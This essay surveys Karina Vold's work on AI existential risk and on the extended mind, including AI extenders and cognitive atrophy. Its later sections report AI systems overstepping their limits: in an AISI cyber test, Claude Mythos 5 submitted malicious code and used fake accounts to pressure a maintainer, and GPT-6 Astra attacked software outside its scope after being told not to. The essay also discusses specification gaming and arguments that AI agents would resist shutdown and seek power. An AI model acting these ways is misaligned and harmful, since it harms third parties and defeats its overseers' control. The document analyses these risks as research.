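# Karina Vold on AI existential risk and human cognition, 2019–2025

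## Vold's career and the two ideas behind her work

Karina Vold is a philosopher of cognitive science and artificial intelligence at the University of Toronto. She writes about whether AI could end humanity and how using AI to think affects human cognition. Her work on the first question relies on the concept of existential risk, which in its narrowest sense means a risk of human extinction. Her work on the second starts from the extended mind thesis, the view that a tool outside the body can be part of a person's mind rather than just an aid to it.

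Vold took a BA in philosophy and political science at Toronto and a PhD in philosophy at McGill, according to the University of Toronto's *Karina Vold*. Her first subject was the extended mind thesis, and as a doctoral student she gave her topic as its metaphysical commitments in a profile also titled *Karina Vold*. In 2017 she began a postdoctoral post at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Her choice of subject puzzled people, as she recalled in the University of Toronto's *In the mind of the machine*: "People were like, really? You're working on AI?" She then returned to Toronto to join the Institute for the History and Philosophy of Science and Technology, and took on a second role as a research lead at the Schwartz Reisman Institute, where AI safety is a focus.

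The philanthropic initiative Schmidt Futures chose Vold for its first group of fifteen AI2050 Early Career Fellows, for a project on what people can learn from machines that outperform them, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Karina Vold recognized with AI2050 Early Career Fellowship*. Schmidt Sciences' *Karina Vold* dates the fellowship to 2022. By July 2026 she was an associate professor and co-led Florea AI, a three-year, US$3.6 million project on chatbots and their users' long-term well-being, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing*. In October, Weinberg's *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (2026) listed her on the core team of the Artificial Consciousness Initiative, a new project of Toronto's philosophy department.

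### What counts as an existential risk

Vold's fullest treatment of existential risk is *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021), a handbook chapter written with Daniel Harris. Vold and Harris begin by noting that scholars disagree about what the term covers. Most scholars count threats of human extinction as existential, but Vold and Harris found only one author who restricts the term to such threats, although two other works describe that narrow definition as the most common. Broader definitions include the worldwide collapse of civilisation, or suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently and drastically loses its technological and moral potential. The choice of definition matters for AI because a future in which machines rule and people live on with no say in anything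 could be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, but not on the narrow one.

Bostrom uses two measures to separate existential risks from the wider class of global catastrophic risks: scope, which is how many people a threat affects, and severity, which is how badly it affects them. An existential risk is extreme on both, affecting all or almost all future generations and causing death or a "permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life". Vold and Harris's clearest example is an asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Other global catastrophic risks are as severe but narrower, or as broad but milder, like the thinning of the ozone layer. Vold and Harris give a large pandemic as an example of a global catastrophic risk, but they also list a global pandemic among the natural sources of existential risk. Pandemics vary in scope and severity,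 so one cannot tell whether a threat is existential from its kind alone.

Vold and Harris mostly confine themselves to extinction, the least disputed case of existential risk, and they distinguish direct risks from indirect ones. A direct existential risk is one where the catastrophe itself kills everyone, such as a gamma ray burst that strikes the whole planet, or enough of a deadly toxin in the atmosphere. Nuclear war is an indirect risk. Today's arsenals could kill people in unprecedented numbers, but the explosions would not reach everybody, and experts put a fairly low probability on human extinction from a nuclear war. The survivors might still die out over a number of years if land became uninhabitable and essential resources ran short.

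AI could in principle pose either kind of risk, though Vold and Harris think a direct risk is even less likely than an indirect one. The indirect category is broad, because almost any disaster could contribute to a chain of events that ends in extinction. Vold and Harris narrow it by asking whether AI would play a *sine qua non* role, meaning that the chain would break without it. This condition is demanding, and it is hard to check for a technology that people use in nearly every sector.

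Vold and Harris also borrow a division of AI risks by origin. Accidents come from systems that behave in ways nobody intended. Structural risks come from the way AI changes its surroundings, above all in politics and military affairs. Misuse is people putting AI to harmful ends. The chapter classes loss of control over an AI system as an accident, an arms race as a structural risk and weapons as misuse. Vold and Harris attach no probabilities to these risks, because extinction has no precedent from which to estimate them. They assess only whether the arguments are coherent.

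### The notebook and the parity argument

The other half of Vold's work goes back to *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which asks where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. One of its examples is Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in imagination, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits, so the rotation on the screen replaces one they would otherwise do in their heads. Clark and Chalmers argue that a process in the world is part of thinking if we would count it as such without hesitation had it happened in someone's head. Later writers call this the parity principle.

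Their best-known case concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and walks there too. People generally agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. A duplicate of Otto whose notebook listed 51st Street would walk there instead, although nothing inside his body was different.

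Vold (2018), in *Overcoming Deadlock*, sets the reasoning out as an argument with two premises:

1. A physical state is part of a mental state of some type when it plays the causal role characteristic of that type.
2. A physical state outside the body can play the same causal role as the bodily states that make up an ordinary mental state of that type.

It follows that states outside the body can be parts of a person's mental states. The first premise is a version of functionalism, the doctrine that something is a belief or a pain because of the role it plays, not because of what it is made of. The example of Otto is meant to support the second premise.

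Not every tool qualifies, and Clark and Chalmers list the features that make Otto's notebook a clear case: he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information, and he automatically endorses what he finds. They mention a fourth feature, that he consciously endorsed the information at some earlier time, but call its status arguable. The notebook also has to be reliably available when he needs it, though he keeps his beliefs when he is briefly without it, such as in the shower, just as Inga keeps hers when she falls asleep. Vold (2015), in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, reads constancy, access and endorsement as conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. For Clark and Chalmers, however, the word "belief" applies less and less clearly as fewer of the features are present. They thought the internet would probably lack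 several of them unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting, a description that fits many more people now than it did in 1998.

### Coupling and constitution

Many philosophers accept everything in Otto's story except the conclusion. They hold a rival account, the embedded view, in which thinking depends on its surroundings, sometimes crucially, but never includes them. For example, a chef who lines up ingredients in the order of use does not have to remember that order. On the embedded view, the row of ingredients helps the chef think, but only as a cause of thinking that stays in the chef's head.

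In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark and his allies of the "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that something is part of a mind because it is causally connected to one. They open with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also note that the nerve cells leading into a muscle are coupled to it but are not part of it. They argue that whether something is part of a mind depends on its own nature, so the debate needs a "mark of the cognitive", and they propose non-derived content. Thoughts have this kind of content because their meaning does not depend on convention, as the meaning of the words in Otto's notebook does. They add that brains process information by their own principles, which common combinations of brain and tool do not follow. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, they call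 the resulting position "contingent intracranialism", the view that minds could extend beyond the head but in fact do not.

Clark, in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, replies that much of the dispute is a misunderstanding. He sees no reason why every part of a mental process should have non-derived content. Adams and Aizawa had not gone so far as to require that, and Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, thinks this concession defeats their argument. Otto's brain takes part whenever he looks something up, so the whole process involves non-derived content and passes their test. As for the alleged fallacy, Piredda advises defenders of the thesis to accept the description but deny that it describes a mistake, since they are proposing to use coupling to find out where a cognitive system ends.

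The charge of fallacy is weaker than the joke suggests. Clark and Chalmers rely on more than coupling. They argue that Otto's notebook functions as a memory, and a rock that he carried everywhere and trusted completely would not. But this only moves the dispute to the premise that role is what counts. The critics have a stronger case against that premise, because a notebook and a memory behave alike only when described coarsely. Human short-term memory, for example, holds about five to seven letters, while a page can hold many more. Piredda replies that an animal with a different memory span would still have a memory. That seems right, but it leaves open how coarse the description can become before anything that stores information counts as a memory.

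Some of Adams and Aizawa's evidence is also out of date. To show that devices process information differently from brains, they observed that gadgets such as personal computers and cell phones could not process language or recognise faces in varied conditions. Computers can now do both. They may well do so differently from brains, but anyone claiming this now needs evidence other than what the machines can't do.

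In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher also reject the charge of fallacy, but they think there is a good question behind it about when thinking spreads across a coupled system. They suggest that it does so only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for the meanings it uses.

### Vold's defence of the thesis

In 2015 Vold used Clark and Chalmers's parity argument against their own view that beliefs can extend but conscious experience cannot. A decade after proposing the argument, they had explained that consciousness may require information to travel at a speed and bandwidth that nothing outside the brain can match. Vold considers three things they could mean. If they mean that no other material exchanges information as fast as neurons do, computers are a counterexample. If they mean that the link between neurons and everything else is too slow, vision is a problem for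 their view, since people see a changing scene in approximately real time. If they mean that only the brain and body have direct access to information, Vold answers that a pair of glasses gives access no less direct than the eye's.

Her point about vision is the least convincing. The fact that light alters experience in real time shows only that it causes experience quickly. Adams and Aizawa would want to know whether anything outside the brain is *part* of the experience. Vold responds by asking why a connection good enough to cause an experience should not be good enough to constitute one, which shifts the burden of proof without settling the question.

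Vold's stronger argument is a dilemma. If speed really does set neurons apart, Clark and Chalmers have to explain why it matters only for conscious states, since a practised driver's unconscious adjustments are also fast. If they can't, Adams and Aizawa can cite the same difference in speed to deny that Otto's belief extends into his notebook.

Vold adds a thought experiment in which doctors replace a patient's failing neurons with silicon chips that do the same job. They house the chips in a device worn around the ear, the "iCog", and wire it into the skull. If silicon is too slow, the device could instead be made of living neurons on a long nerve fibre. It would then differ from the rest of the brain only in location, which doesn't matter under the parity principle. Vold concludes that if the parity argument works for unconscious beliefs, nobody has yet given a good reason why it should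 fail for consciousness. Chalmers had already granted that consciousness extends in some possible worlds, so the iCog by itself does little to challenge his position. He could also deny that functional role makes a state conscious, which is close to what he believes anyway. Vold acknowledges this option but replies that a defender of the parity principle would need to explain the exception. In another paper, *The What And Where Of Mental States*, she argues for the extended mind without relying on functionalism.

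Three years later, in *Overcoming Deadlock*, she treated the question of whether the embedded or the extended view is accurate as a stalemate, and asked instead which view there is better reason to adopt. The main case for the embedded view comes from Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*. He points out that understanding Germany's invasion of Poland requires knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that doesn't make the economy part of the invasion. He argues that if the embedded view explains everything the extended view does, scientists should keep the embedded view because it requires less change to existing ideas.

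Vold answers by appealing to the extended view's simplicity, usefulness and explanatory power. On that view, Otto's and Inga's actions have the same explanation: each wanted to see the exhibition and believed the museum was on 53rd Street. The embedded view needs an extra step about what is written in Otto's notebook, here and whenever else he acts on it. On usefulness, Vold cites Neil Levy, who argues that people with addictions do better by changing their surroundings than by relying on willpower. Levy thinks the extended view encourages them to make such changes, though Vold admits that the embedded view might too.

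As evidence of the extended view's explanatory power, Vold cites a group of people with Alzheimer's disease in St. Louis. They scored so badly on standard tests that they should have been in full-time care, yet they coped while living alone. Home visits revealed message centres, labelled photographs, memory books, and kitchen tools and chequebooks left in plain sight. Vold argues that the extended view explains both their success and the steep decline that often follows when such patients move into an institution, because the move removes part of their minds. The case is strong evidence against tests that measure only unaided memory, but much weaker evidence against the embedded view. Rupert discusses nearly the same example, elderly people who manage at home but not in an institution, and finds that the embedded view explains it adequately, since these people depended on cues that were taken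 away.

Vold's ethical reasons have a similar difficulty. Levy proposes that if the mind includes its tools, interfering with them is, other things being equal, ethically on a par with interfering with the brain. Stealing Otto's notebook would be closer to kicking him in the head than to stealing his gym bag. But Levy concedes that a defender of the embedded view can reach the same verdict by holding that interfering with a tool is as bad as interfering with a brain to the extent that the same reasons apply. So the case for protecting the tools people think with does not depend on whether those tools are part of the mind. A theory's good effect on patients also does not show that the theory is true. Vold calls her reasons normative and says that some of them are not decisive on their own.

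The two views differ on how much credit people get for thinking they do with tools. Vold takes an example from C. King's article *Learning Disability and the Extended Mind* (2016). Dana decides as well as anyone when she can lay out her options in a diagram, but very poorly when she has to do it in her head. If neurons alone make up the mind, then the more Dana relies on the diagram, the less of the thinking is hers. On the extended view, the good decision is fully her own. Vold thinks this view is more accurate, and it is certainly kinder. But it would also credit people with whatever a well-integrated tool does for them, even if the tool does nearly all the work. Dana's example doesn't show why that could be a problem, because a diagram is such a simple tool.

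## The argument that AI could escape human control

Vold and Harris wrote *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* in 2019. It came out online in 2021 and in print in 2024. In a Future of Life Institute profile, Vold later explained that they wanted to convince philosophers and other academics, who at the time still needed convincing, and to give university teachers a text for their courses. Much of the chapter deals with the control problem, the possibility that people could not control an AI system much more capable than they are. Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had each defended this worry in a book, but Vold and Harris found that hardly anyone had set out the reasoning explicitly. Their version has four premises and three conclusions:

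- P1. People could build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence.
- P2. If a system had that advantage over human intelligence, people might be unable to control it.
- C1. So people could build an AI system that they cannot control.
- P3. How capable an AI system is does not logically fix what goals it has.
- C2. So people could build an AI system that they cannot control and whose goals conflict with human values.
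- P4. AI systems are likely to arrive at certain subgoals that harm human interests.
- C3. So people could build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence.

They present this as a reconstruction of other people's reasoning, and raise objections to it as they go.

### Losing control

Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean an advantage large enough to dominate the world, while Vold and Harris mean only a capacity well above human level in relevant domains. Bostrom's definition makes P2 almost true by definition, but P1 is then hard to establish. P1 is much easier to accept under the weaker definition, but P2 needs more support because people already control many machines that outperform them at some tasks.

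The traditional argument for P1 appeals to an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one more intelligent than itself. That machine could do the same, and so on until the process produced a superintelligence, which would far exceed human performance in virtually every domain. Vold and Harris add that the process might start with a more modest system, such as a narrow one that can improve its own architecture. They illustrate this with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which got better at games by playing against itself, though they admit in a footnote that AlphaZero could not have set off an explosion.

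Vold and Harris use the instrumental convergence thesis to argue that almost any advanced system able to improve itself would have a reason to do so. The thesis holds that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same useful subgoals, and greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Self-improvement might still stall. Yoshua Bengio speculates that a "wall-of-complexity" limits every kind of intelligence, which might partly explain why animals with bigger brains than ours are not smarter. David Chalmers lists other obstacles: the system might find that the drawbacks of improvements outweigh the benefits, its designers might give it a motive not to improve, or it might run short of resources. Vold and Harris agree with Chalmers that nobody has a conclusive argument against these obstacles. They conclude that an intelligence explosion is neither inevitable nor impossible,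 which is enough for P1.

P1 has better support from arguments that don't depend on an intelligence explosion or on guesses about a future machine's goals. Eric Drexler points out that a system does not need a drive to improve itself if people have incentives to improve it. It may not need to be superintelligent either, if it runs something as critical as a stock market or military decision-making.

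To support P2, Vold and Harris use what Russell calls the "gorilla problem". The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, because humans are more intelligent, and humans could end up in the same position with AI. The cases differ in that gorillas did not design humans. Vold and Harris also argue that advanced systems are opaque and unpredictable. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it made winning moves that neither its engineers nor expert players foresaw. If experts cannot predict a system, it could go wrong before they can step in. But AlphaGo is an odd example, because nobody lost control of it, and people knew exactly what it was designed to do even though they could not predict its moves.

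### Orthogonality and human values

A system that nobody controls could still be harmless. P3 restates Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, in which intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. Russell imagines asking a machine to stop the oceans from turning acidic. The machine invents a catalyst that does this but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates.

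Steven Pinker finds the idea of a superintelligence with such narrow goals "self-refuting". Michael Chorost argues that by the time an AI could imagine covering the Earth in solar panels, one of Bostrom's scenarios, it would know that doing so was wrong. Thomas Metzinger thinks that a superintelligence would be better than people at moral reasoning and therefore benevolent. Vold and Harris reply with Hume's point that claims about what is do not imply claims about what ought to be, so even a very intelligent system might never arrive at any moral facts. But an AI does not have to derive morality from physics, since it can learn what people consider wrong from what they write. A better reply is that it could know that something is wrong and still do it, as many intelligent people do.

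The step to C2 has a gap because C1 is about what people could build, while P3 is only about what is logically possible. A car's top speed does not logically determine its fuel, but that does not mean anyone could build the world's fastest car to run on milk. Similarly, the methods that make an AI system capable might also shape its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers it a fair concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have some arbitrary desire.

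The value alignment problem is how to give AI good values. Vold and Harris see three difficulties. One is identifying human values, which people are often confused about and cultures seem to disagree on. Designers would have to find either a single value that all others reduce to, such as happiness, or a whole set of values, some of which may conflict irreconcilably.

Another difficulty is that people misstate what they want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat because his food turned to gold too. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot that scores points for the dirt it cleans up gets the most points by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Researchers use the term "specification gaming" for scoring well in a way the designer did not intend.

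The remaining difficulty, which comes from a 2018 article by Vold and Huw Price, is that human values are not all that good. People are far from reliably friendly to one another or to other species. Superintelligent machines that merely met human standards could amplify human failings, and machines that fixed today's values in place could prevent moral progress. Vold and Harris call this the problem of human moral imperfection. It is a serious problem, but it does not support C2, because it concerns AI whose goals match human values, while C2 is about AI whose goals conflict with them.

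C2 claims only that a misaligned system is possible, so it would be true even if alignment were easy. The difficulty of alignment affects how likely such a system is. The chapter is dated on that question because it treats alignment largely as a matter of specifying goals correctly and completely. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that language models understand morality well enough to recognise what a badly worded goal is meant to achieve. Russell had imagined a machine that, when asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run drug trials. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o and got the reply that it would not do this because the goal was to end suffering and save lives.

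### From useful subgoals to harmful ones

P4 is meant to explain how an AI with an innocent goal could still be dangerous. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter, energy, space and time, so Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro expect advanced systems to acquire resources. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent AI given the goal of making paperclips takes over much of the Earth's natural resources, including those people need to survive. Vold and Harris complain of a "dearth" of critical discussion and compelling examples on this point. Vold has since listed the strength of the instrumental convergence thesis among her research interests in her Future of Life Institute profile. Other philosophers have supplied some of the missing criticism.

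P4 is a stronger claim than the thesis behind it, because systems could converge on the same subgoals without those subgoals harming anyone. Thorstad argues that Bostrom's statement of the thesis conflates the claim that things like power would help agents reach many goals with the claim that agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Even together, these claims do not establish that there would be an existential catastrophe, which requires agents to pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses its own. As an example, Thorstad says he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

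Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. A function represents these desires by assigning higher numbers to the ways the world might be that satisfy her better. Gallow then gives Sia a choice of *n* acts and asks whether she has a better than 1 in *n* chance of choosing a particular one. He finds that she tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no tendency towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. For example, if Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would delay her.

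This result counts against P4 and against Vold and Harris's reason for expecting a system to improve itself. But it depends on the desires being random, which Gallow grants only for the sake of argument. Companies train AI systems to finish long and difficult tasks, and money, computing power and access to other people's systems are useful for many of those. So real systems may be more inclined than Sia to gather resources, though not necessarily without limit.

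Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to establish convergence with mathematical proofs. As Thorstad presents it, their model defines the power an agent has in a state *s* as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here V* is the most reward the agent could collect over time starting from *s*, R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now, and γ is the weight given to later rewards. The average is over the rewards the agent might have. Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options give an agent more power under most ways of shuffling rewards among states. Shutdown leads only to more shutdown, so another option is usually better. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will choose to shut down, but most ways of shuffling those values would produce an agent that prefers to stay on.

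One of Thorstad's objections is that power in this sense is just being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent whose goal is to save the whales would want it too. He also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. According to the theorem, most agents should enter Dreamland. Either Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger, or a sophisticated agent would see that entering it amounts to being switched off, in which case counting an agent's options is a poor guide to how it will behave. I don't see a good way for the counting argument to avoid this dilemma.

 

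His last objection is that an agent could not easily have had the shuffled values. Someone who helps an old woman across the street is not just lucky to lack the values of a person who would rob her. Training might shape an AI's values as reliably as upbringing shapes a person's, though whether it does is an empirical question.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute another claim on Bostrom's list, that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because doing so helps to achieve them. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because the abandoned goal is no longer its own. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter called this a debate over words. On the commenter's view, the AI to fear is one that cares about its goal the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, and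 it would keep the goal because it could foresee what giving it up would lead to. Gallow's model also counts against their conclusion, since preserving desires is one of the three tendencies he finds. The timing problem may show that an agent can rationally drop its goals, but that is a weak reason to expect an AI to let people change them.

### How much the argument proves

C3 is only the claim that people *could* build a dangerous AI, and it does not strictly depend on P4. If C2 is true because an uncontrollable system could have any goal, such a system could have a lethal one. P4 matters because it would make the danger more likely by extending it to systems with harmless goals. Gallow and Thorstad therefore do not refute C3, but they weaken the case for treating the danger as more than a remote possibility.

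Vold and Harris call the risk "(very) low probability", after saying that they would not assign probabilities. Nothing in the argument supports that estimate, since its conclusion is only that escape is possible, and something possible can have a chance of one in a million or nine in ten. They say the risk depends on what might motivate an advanced AI and how much it could do in the real world.

They also say the argument supports only an indirect risk, because no AI in the scenarios directly eliminates the whole population. Russell's catalyst seems to be a counterexample, because their test for a direct risk is whether the catastrophe can reach everyone, and a loss of oxygen would. They may be treating unintended harm as indirect, though harm can be unintended and still direct.

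Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks whom "humanity" includes in arguments like this one. If people are essentially minds rather than organisms, some AI systems might count as "us", and a future in which only they survived might not be our extinction. Vold and Harris mostly avoid the problem by focusing on the extinction of the human species.

### Consciousness and deliberate harm

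Critics such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun criticize the argument for treating machines as if they were human. Vold and Harris reply that the argument does not require an AI to be conscious, emotional or malicious. They quote Stephen Hawking, who compares the AI to someone who runs a hydroelectric project and floods an anthill without any malice toward ants.

Vold and Harris are less consistent later in the chapter, when they discuss a scenario from Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues in which a powerful AI wipes out humanity to prevent interference with its objectives. They suggest that such deliberate malice seems to assume "something akin to consciousness or strong intentionality", and they think artificial consciousness is far off. But killing people because they are in the way does not require malice. It can be a means to an end, like the paperclip maker's use of the Earth's resources.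 Vold and Harris explain in a footnote that by a system's "motivations" they mean only its subgoals or strategies, and this scenario requires nothing more. That artificial consciousness is far off is therefore no reason to discount the scenario.

Vold has since said that building a conscious AI, meaning one that has experiences, does not seem a good idea. She argues in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that beings with experiences often have moral rights, such as a right not to suffer pain or a right to pursue their own goals, and that people already fail to protect the animals that have them. She would rather use AI as a tool for the well-being of people and other species. In her 2025 interview with the University of Toronto, she worried that people might wrongly treat AI as conscious. She said that computer scientists sometimes use psychological terms "too fast and loose", whereas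 animal researchers need strong evidence to establish that a lobster feels pain. If the public gets used to thinking of AI systems as conscious, it might give them protections that it denies to other species. Conscious AI would also make the control problem harder, since people could hardly respect a system's right to pursue its own goals while keeping the power to change them.

### Two assumptions, seven years on

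Vold and Harris wrote that no general AI systems existed yet and that many scholars thought them a long way off. They defined general intelligence as the ability to use the same core set of cognitive resources for a wide range of tasks. Language models now meet that definition, and people increasingly give them long tasks without supervision, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, AISI, 2026). If an intelligence explosion has to start from general AI, that condition is now met.

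Vold and Harris also doubted whether specification gaming in the simple systems of their day was evidence about more intelligent ones. An incident at AISI in July 2026 is relevant here. AISI was testing whether models could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

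In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) quotes AISI's count of 19 such actions in 122 runs across several models, 17 of them by Mythos 5. He calls this "genie behavior". Vold and Harris had listed the "genie problem" as another name for King Midas's problem.

Flaws in the test were partly responsible. Cyber Daily reported that a configuration error had left the tasks without an apparent solution, and that AISI thought this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The testers had also not told the models to avoid social engineering, because they had not thought it necessary. In its first report, AISI could not say when the model understood that its actions were real.

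In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

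This behaviour is closer to P4 than to specification gaming, because the model broke into other people's software as a means to an end and did not exploit a flaw in its scoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one of the underlying problems as a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". The simulations also weaken Thorstad's appeal to GPT-4o's answer about tumours, and Chorost's assumption that an AI that knows something is wrong won't do it, because a model's statements about right and wrong are poor evidence of how it will act during a task. Still, pressuring a software maintainer falls far short of the permanent disempowerment of humanity that Thorstad asks defenders of the argument to make plausible.

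The problem may not go away as models improve. Newer Claude models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). In other AISI simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the scope of the test after being told not to (Markovic, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

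## AI tools as parts of the mind

Otto's notebook and Dana's diagram store or arrange information, but they don't process it. In 2019 Vold and José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher at the Universitat Politècnica de València, asked what changes when the tool can itself recognise faces, translate or plan. Their paper *AI Extenders* defines a cognitive extender as an external thing, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a person and helps them think, "such that all – or more than – its positive effect is lost" in its absence. An AI extender is one that runs on AI. Drugs don't count because they act on the brain, nor does a rule of thumb that someone has learned, because it is now in the brain.

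Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A for the person and E for the tool, and distinguish five situations:

- A[E]: the tool extends the person, who still acts as one individual.
- A + E: the person and the tool work side by side.
- A ← E: the tool replaces the person.
- AE: the person has internalised the tool's method and no longer needs the tool.
- A[∅]: the person is left without the tool.

Their main example is translation. Someone who has a program translate a whole novel has outsourced the job. Someone who studies the program's output and picks up elegant ways of translating has internalised part of its method. The third case is a person who works with an interactive translator every day, giving it the easy passages, keeping the ones she expects it to get wrong, and correcting whatever makes no sense. If she knows a little of both languages, the result will be much better than she or the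 program could manage alone. A good team can also do better than its members, so this improvement doesn't by itself distinguish A[E] from A + E. The distinction depends on the program having no autonomy and on her having reorganised her own thinking around it.

The words "or more than" are there to cover cognitive atrophy, a loss of unaided ability that comes from relying on a tool. Some invented scores, out of 100, show how to detect it:

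| Translator | Before the tool | With the tool | After losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 85 | 60 |
| Ben | 60 | 85 | 50 |
| Chloe | 60 | 85 | 70 |

Ana loses exactly the 25 points that the tool gave her. Ben loses 35, and the extra ten are due to atrophy. Detecting the atrophy requires knowing what Ben could do before he had the tool, because a large fall from 85 can come from losing the tool alone, as Ana's does.

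Chloe keeps ten points because she learned something. Strictly speaking, her tool was never an extender, since part of its benefit remained after it was taken away, even if she used it just as Ana did. It is odd that whether a tool is part of someone's mind depends on what happens after she stops using it.

Ana may have lost something as well. If David never had the tool and went from 60 to 68 through practice over the same period, Ana has missed eight points of improvement, even though her skill has not atrophied.

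### Abilities, risks and recommendations

Hernández-Orallo and Vold list 14 kinds of ability that AI could extend. Three concern perception and movement: seeing, hearing, and sensing and acting on the world. Six more are memory, attention, planning, navigation, reasoning with numbers and logic, and forming new concepts. Another four are largely social: understanding and expression, communication, emotion and self-control, and working out what other people think. The last is metacognition, or knowing what one can and can't do, which for someone extended by a tool includes knowing the tool's limits. Their examples include an assistant that finds the best possible way to tell someone they are fired. Some of the others, such as software that answers email or rewrites a text to make it clearer, are now ordinary.

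They sort the ethical problems into five groups. The first is atrophy and safety. People tend to avoid mental effort when they can, so relying on a more capable tool may weaken their own abilities. This endangers A[∅], the person whose tool has failed or is no longer available.

The second group concerns moral status and identity. They think a tool deserves more protection the more its user depends on it and integrates it into their thinking. Nobody should interfere with it without permission, or take it away because its user can no longer pay. A alone should own whatever A[E] creates, whereas the partners in A + E would share ownership of what they create. As with Otto's notebook, the case for protection would hold even if the tool were only an aid, but the ownership claim depends more on the tool being part of the person.

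The third problem is responsibility, which software licences usually place on the user. If the law forbids an autonomous system from doing a job, a company can put a person in front of the same system and call the result an extended human. The fourth problem is interference and control. An extender has to model its user to help, and a company could use that model for surveillance or manipulation.

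The fifth is education and assessment. Hernández-Orallo and Vold ask whether college exams should test students with their tools (A[E]) or without them (A[∅]), and suggest that removing a well-integrated tool might be unethical. That seems to depend on the exam's purpose, since a hospital may need to know what a doctor can do when the computers are down.

Their recommendations follow from these problems. Developers should decide whether they are building an autonomous system or one meant for close coupling with its user, which requires expertise in human cognition. Psychologists should study people before, during and after they use extenders. Regulators should cover extenders as well as autonomous systems, because otherwise someone could use extended people to get around the rules. They should also certify what happens when an extender changes or stops working.

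Hernández-Orallo and Vold also want users to be able to remove an extender without being left disabled. But by their own definition, removing an extender takes away everything it provided. A designer can promise at most Ana's result, not Ben's.

### Does relying on AI cause atrophy?

Most experiments compare people who used AI with people who didn't, so they are better at finding the gap between Ana and David than at finding someone like Ben. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, 354 people worked on fractions. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the answers, for the first 12 problems. The researchers removed it without warning for the last three. The AI group solved 57% of those and the control group 74%.

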